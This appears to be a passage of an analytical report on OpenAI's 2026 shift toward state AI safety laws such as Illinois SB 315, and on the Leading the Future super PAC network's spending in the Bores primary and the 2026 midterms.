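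OpenAI changed its position most visibly in Illinois. In April 2026 it was backing SB 3444, a bill to shield frontier developers from liability if their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support for the bill had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

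In May the company endorsed a very different bill, SB 315. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that the bill requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could be killed or seriously hurt. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

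SB 315 was negotiated, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier put forward a stricter proposal that added child-protection duties for chatbots. Anthropic supported that version too. Edly-Allen said she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks, but she did not say whose they were.

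Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the wider plan, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", OpenAI helps pass similar laws in large states one by one, until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He told Politico that he had modelled it on the tech industry's lobbying on data privacy, which secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. People cannot sue under the three frontier AI laws either, because only each state's attorney general can enforce them.

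### A change of policy or a choice of venue

Some of the best evidence that the change was real comes from Calvin, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics. He had expected the company to press Illinois to copy California and New York and leave out audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had seemed "extremely reactive and haphazard", but that its approach in Illinois looked like a deliberate reset.

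Lehane (2026) went further in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national safety rules and writing that developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet safety standards. He also endorsed four California bills, including SB 1119, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. The endorsements still had some value, since the company had helped persuade Newsom to veto SB 1047 at the same stage.

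The sceptical reading is that OpenAI lobbies wherever it can get the best terms. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that the company was working through the states while its president helped to fund a super PAC that wanted federal law to override state laws. She argues that OpenAI cares most about who writes the rules. Lehane's account partly supports her. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, and that the only issue was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

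OpenAI still supports preemption. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. A month later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" beyond a short list of common requirements. By September he was writing that harmonisation should not stop those requirements from changing.

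The audits are the hardest fact for the sceptics to explain, because OpenAI accepted a requirement that it had avoided in two other states. But auditors only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. Dharia and Borgia explain that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could still override the state law.

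OpenAI has accepted more regulation than it wanted in 2025, while keeping a large role in drafting it. Airbnb did much the same once cities were determined to regulate it. But Airbnb promised cooperation in its Community Compact, then sued San Francisco, and agreed to remove unregistered listings only in the settlement. OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed the Illinois audits while legislators were still debating them.

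Just before the 2026 midterms, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI's plans for the new Congress included "community compacts" to calm local opposition to data centres. He had used the same name at Airbnb. The company also planned to propose state laws giving residents a say in how developers build the centres and what the community gets in return. It wanted people to call the centres "AI compute campuses".

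### Lobbyists instead of users

None of the reporting on these campaigns describes OpenAI organising ChatGPT users to vote, lobby or testify, which was Airbnb's most distinctive method. That doesn't prove OpenAI has never tried, but a campaign on the scale of Airbnb's would have been hard to miss. OpenAI had enough users for one, with about 250 million active users in 2024, according to what Lehane told Albergotti that year, but they didn't face a similar threat. Proposition F would have cut into Airbnb hosts' income, while someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails loses nothing obvious if OpenAI has to hire an auditor.

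OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Airbnb's host clubs was the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which recruited organisations. OpenAI funded the coalition, but several people involved did not know this, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation described in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling". Airbnb's clubs had a similar problem with independence, but the hosts knew which company was helping them.

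OpenAI has instead hired people with political connections. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three additions to its state policy staff in September. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for Meta and for Georgia's Republican House speaker, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, a former National Governors Association official, works on state cyber defence. The hires suit a strategy that depends on governors. Harvill-Childs may also help in Republican states, where Politico doubted that Lehane, a Democrat, would have much influence.

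In the autumn of 2026, Lehane also sent a memo on the 2028 election to about six possible presidential candidates and several members of Congress, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026). Politico published the memo the day before the midterms, and OpenAI's newsletter ran it as an essay two days later.

In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered voters the New Deal. He recommends a "third path" between letting AI advance without limits and leaving it to "a self-appointed elite". He cites his own polling, in which 66% of voters supported continued AI development and 24% wanted a pause. But the 66% included 53% who wanted stronger safeguards. If that 53% is a share of all voters, 77% wanted either stronger safeguards or a pause.

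Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TechCrunch that the essay marked a noticeable shift from OpenAI's agenda of the previous year, which centred on faster development and fewer regulatory barriers. She objected to the New Deal comparison because a private company was using it to argue for policies that would benefit itself, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*.

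Lehane also warned in the memo that a Democrat who backed a moratorium on data centres at an early campaign event might regret it if the United States then lost its lead to China for lack of computing power. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as calling this "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq". Like Fairshake, he was telling politicians that opposing his industry could lose them an election, though he did not threaten, as Fairshake had, to spend money to make that happen.

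## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the group that threatened to spend money against politicians, launched on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network said in its announcement, quoted by Transformer, that it would support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*).

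Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy. Vlasto is the clearest link to crypto because he remained a Fairshake spokesman while running the new network, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*.

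### Fairshake's structure with different donors

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Arm for Democrats | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Arm for Republicans | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Nonprofit | Stand With Crypto, linked to Coinbase, is the nearest equivalent | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) |
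| Vlasto's role | Spokesman and media strategist | Co-leader |

The advertising was similar too. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the closest the ad came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. In Illinois the same month, AI and crypto groups ran ads that promised to fight the Trump administration and rarely mentioned either industry, according to Fortune (2026).

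Leading the Future differs from Fairshake mainly in its donors. Fairshake raised most of its money from companies, whereas Leading the Future's super PAC relied on a few rich individuals. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them. The super PAC had reported $75.8 million in receipts by 30 June 2026 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*), so these four people supplied nearly all of its money. OpenAI can therefore distance itself from the network more easily than Coinbase could from Fairshake.

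### Announced and reported money

The network announced a fundraising total of $125 million for 2025, and by April 2026 it put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $64 million more than the main super PAC had reported by June.

Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, and some may be money that donors had promised but not paid. The Brockmans had committed $50 million and paid half. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman had told staff by 1 October that he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". It is unclear whether the network's totals included the second half.

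The federal filings may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Predictions of a repeat

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen correctly predicted to the New York Times that other sectors would "try to duplicate" Fairshake's strategy. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* reported that AI donors were drawing on crypto's success in 2024.

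When the network launched, Transformer argued that Fairshake had shown such spending "gets results", because Fairshake had won almost all its 2024 races and Congress had become very friendly to crypto. Other predictions were based on Lehane himself. A friend of his told Lapowsky, "He doesn't miss," and his critics feared that he was very good at this work.

Fairshake's win rate was weak evidence that the AI groups could repeat its success, because most of its candidates were probably going to win anyway. Molly White was more cautious than Transformer, calling the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

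### Lehane's and OpenAI's part

Lehane helped Leading the Future at the start, but accounts differ on how much he did and when he stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in the first conversations, in early 2025, about the need to shape AI policy in the industry's favour. In April 2026 Lapowsky cited a report in The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then reported that he was among several people who had advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI.

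According to the same article, people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, which is weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and said he had no current involvement. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way".

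Accounts conflict more sharply over whether OpenAI gave money. On 3 May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI had also told Wired that May that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to either group.

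Leamer may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He also said that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it without a direct gift. That would make most of his account consistent with the denials, but it would not explain the phrase "corporate funders". Public filings cannot settle this, because the nonprofit's donors can stay anonymous.

OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It did not mention Lehane's advice. It criticised astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

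The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the network. The documented donations are consistent with OpenAI's claim that it gave nothing to the super PAC. But OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors and its policy chief had helped with the planning, so the company and the super PAC were less separate than the claim suggested.

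Some OpenAI staff had pressed Lehane about the network at a tense meeting in May. Fearn reported that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, so the total is a poor measure of how many colleagues shared his view. The donors also included Jason Wolfe, a safety researcher who had welcomed the June statement. Separately, people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates, including Alex Bores.

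### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Bores, a New York assemblyman and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. He told Lapowsky that the network had announced its opposition so early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, also thought the spending was partly a signal to other politicians.

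The attack ads focused on immigration and accused Bores of "enabling ICE", the federal deportation agency, because he had worked at Palantir, a software company with an ICE contract. Bores says he left because of that contract. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

Bores also had wealthy allies. Public First, the rival network that favours stricter AI rules, is structured much like Leading the Future. It has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a third that works with both parties, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

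Rogelberg counts about $8 million spent by Leading the Future against Bores and $19 million by groups supporting him, or $27 million in all. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the total at $21.3 million but includes only the two main networks. That leaves out Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million, and Guardrails Alliance, which spent nearly $300,000. These two groups account for almost half of the gap.

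Much of the rest may come from how the two reports count Leading the Future's spending. Mission Local attributes $6 million to it, all through Think Big, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives more than $8.1 million. Adding the lower figure to the roughly $15 million that Stan attributes to Public First gives about $21 million, very close to Sledge's total. On any of these counts, Bores's allies spent about twice as much as Leading the Future. By contrast, Airbnb had outspent its opponents about eight to one on Proposition F.

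No public record shows Anthropic or OpenAI paying for the ads, though Rogelberg's headline describes the race as a proxy war between them. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action could not be used for elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC that spring. Anthropic's gift may have helped indirectly by freeing other donors' money for the campaign.

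On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, but it is doubtful that the group caused his defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City.

The industry also gained little from Lasher's victory. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In an article reposted by Encode AI, the policy commentator Dean Ball said it was not "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

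Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. But Bores's allies had also spent up to $19 million, and it is impossible to tell from these figures how much their money helped him and how much the backlash did. Fairshake had quickly claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, but Vlasto's statement after Bores's primary did not name him.

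### Do voters care more about AI than crypto?

The day before the vote, Piper called the Leading the Future network a spectacular failure and "a bet against AI's own importance", and argued that the crypto method does not work for AI. Most voters give crypto little attention, so a politician gains little by fighting the industry, and the industry can safely attack politicians on other subjects. But Americans are starting to care a great deal about AI, Piper wrote, so an attack from the AI industry can bring its target publicity and sympathy.

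Bores lost, so her verdict was premature, at least on whether he would win. His close second place fits her argument, but it could also be explained more simply by his allies having more money.

Polls support only part of the argument, since many voters dislike AI but don't base their vote on it. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But the research firm Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, even after rising more than any other issue.

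The crypto industry's failure to stop Juliana Stratton in Illinois also weakens the argument, since nothing suggests that voters had become interested in crypto. Public inattention is evidently not enough for the method to succeed.

AI's importance may have hurt Leading the Future more by motivating opposing donors than by swaying voters. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to its affiliated super PAC. These employees care about AI policy because they build the technology, and their money helped defend a candidate the industry had targeted.

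The network's attempt to frighten other politicians also had limits. After the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate race while attacking AI super PACs, Axios reported. One state race is weak evidence about Congress, but it shows that a legislator could openly defy the industry and win.

### The RAISE Act endorsement

In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending about $8 million opposing the law's sponsor. Vlasto cited the endorsement when he told CNBC that the network was not against state laws.

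The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Bores had pushed for a stricter bill, and Leading the Future supported Governor Hochul's weaker version but still wanted a single national framework. Even Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach. He and Vlasto disagree mainly about how much Congress must do before preempting state laws.

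Build American AI also endorsed Illinois's SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did and after the legislature passed it. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Leading the Future and its nonprofit had thus moved towards OpenAI's position and away from groups aligned with their largest source of money. Transformer pointed out the similarity to OpenAI's own shift, though the similarity is only circumstantial evidence of influence.

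### The general election

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win, so these records, like Fairshake's, may not show that the spending changed results. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and candidates who would have won without its money still count towards that aim.

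The network spent little on the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny put Leading the Future's general election spending at $7.4 million by 26 October, with $34 million left. According to Stan, the final figure was about $10 million, spent mostly in safe seats.

Claypool's explanation was that the companies had underestimated how much people hated new data centres. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network may also have wanted to keep a reserve, as Fairshake had done, and it finished with just over $20 million.

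Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million, which includes money for Graham's primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

White's race-by-race results make it possible to separate Leading the Future's bets from those of Public First and of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. The main ones were:

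| Group | Candidate it backed or opposed | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million | No |
| Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina House, in the primary | $509,000 | No |
| Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), Alabama House, in the primary | $960,000 | No |
| Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R), Colorado House | $600,000 | Yes |
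| Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate, in the primary | $263,000 | Yes |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers (R), Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins (R), Maine Senate | $810,000 | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | For Ashley Hinson (R), Iowa Senate | $171,000 | No |

Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican in a very good year for Democrats, so the national swing may explain these results without any backlash against AI money. Leading the Future's two losses also account for a small share of its spending. It had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, and it spent far less on any general election race than the $64 million crypto spent in Ohio.

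The change of control in Congress may matter more to the network than either loss. In July Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". But the Democrats won Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).
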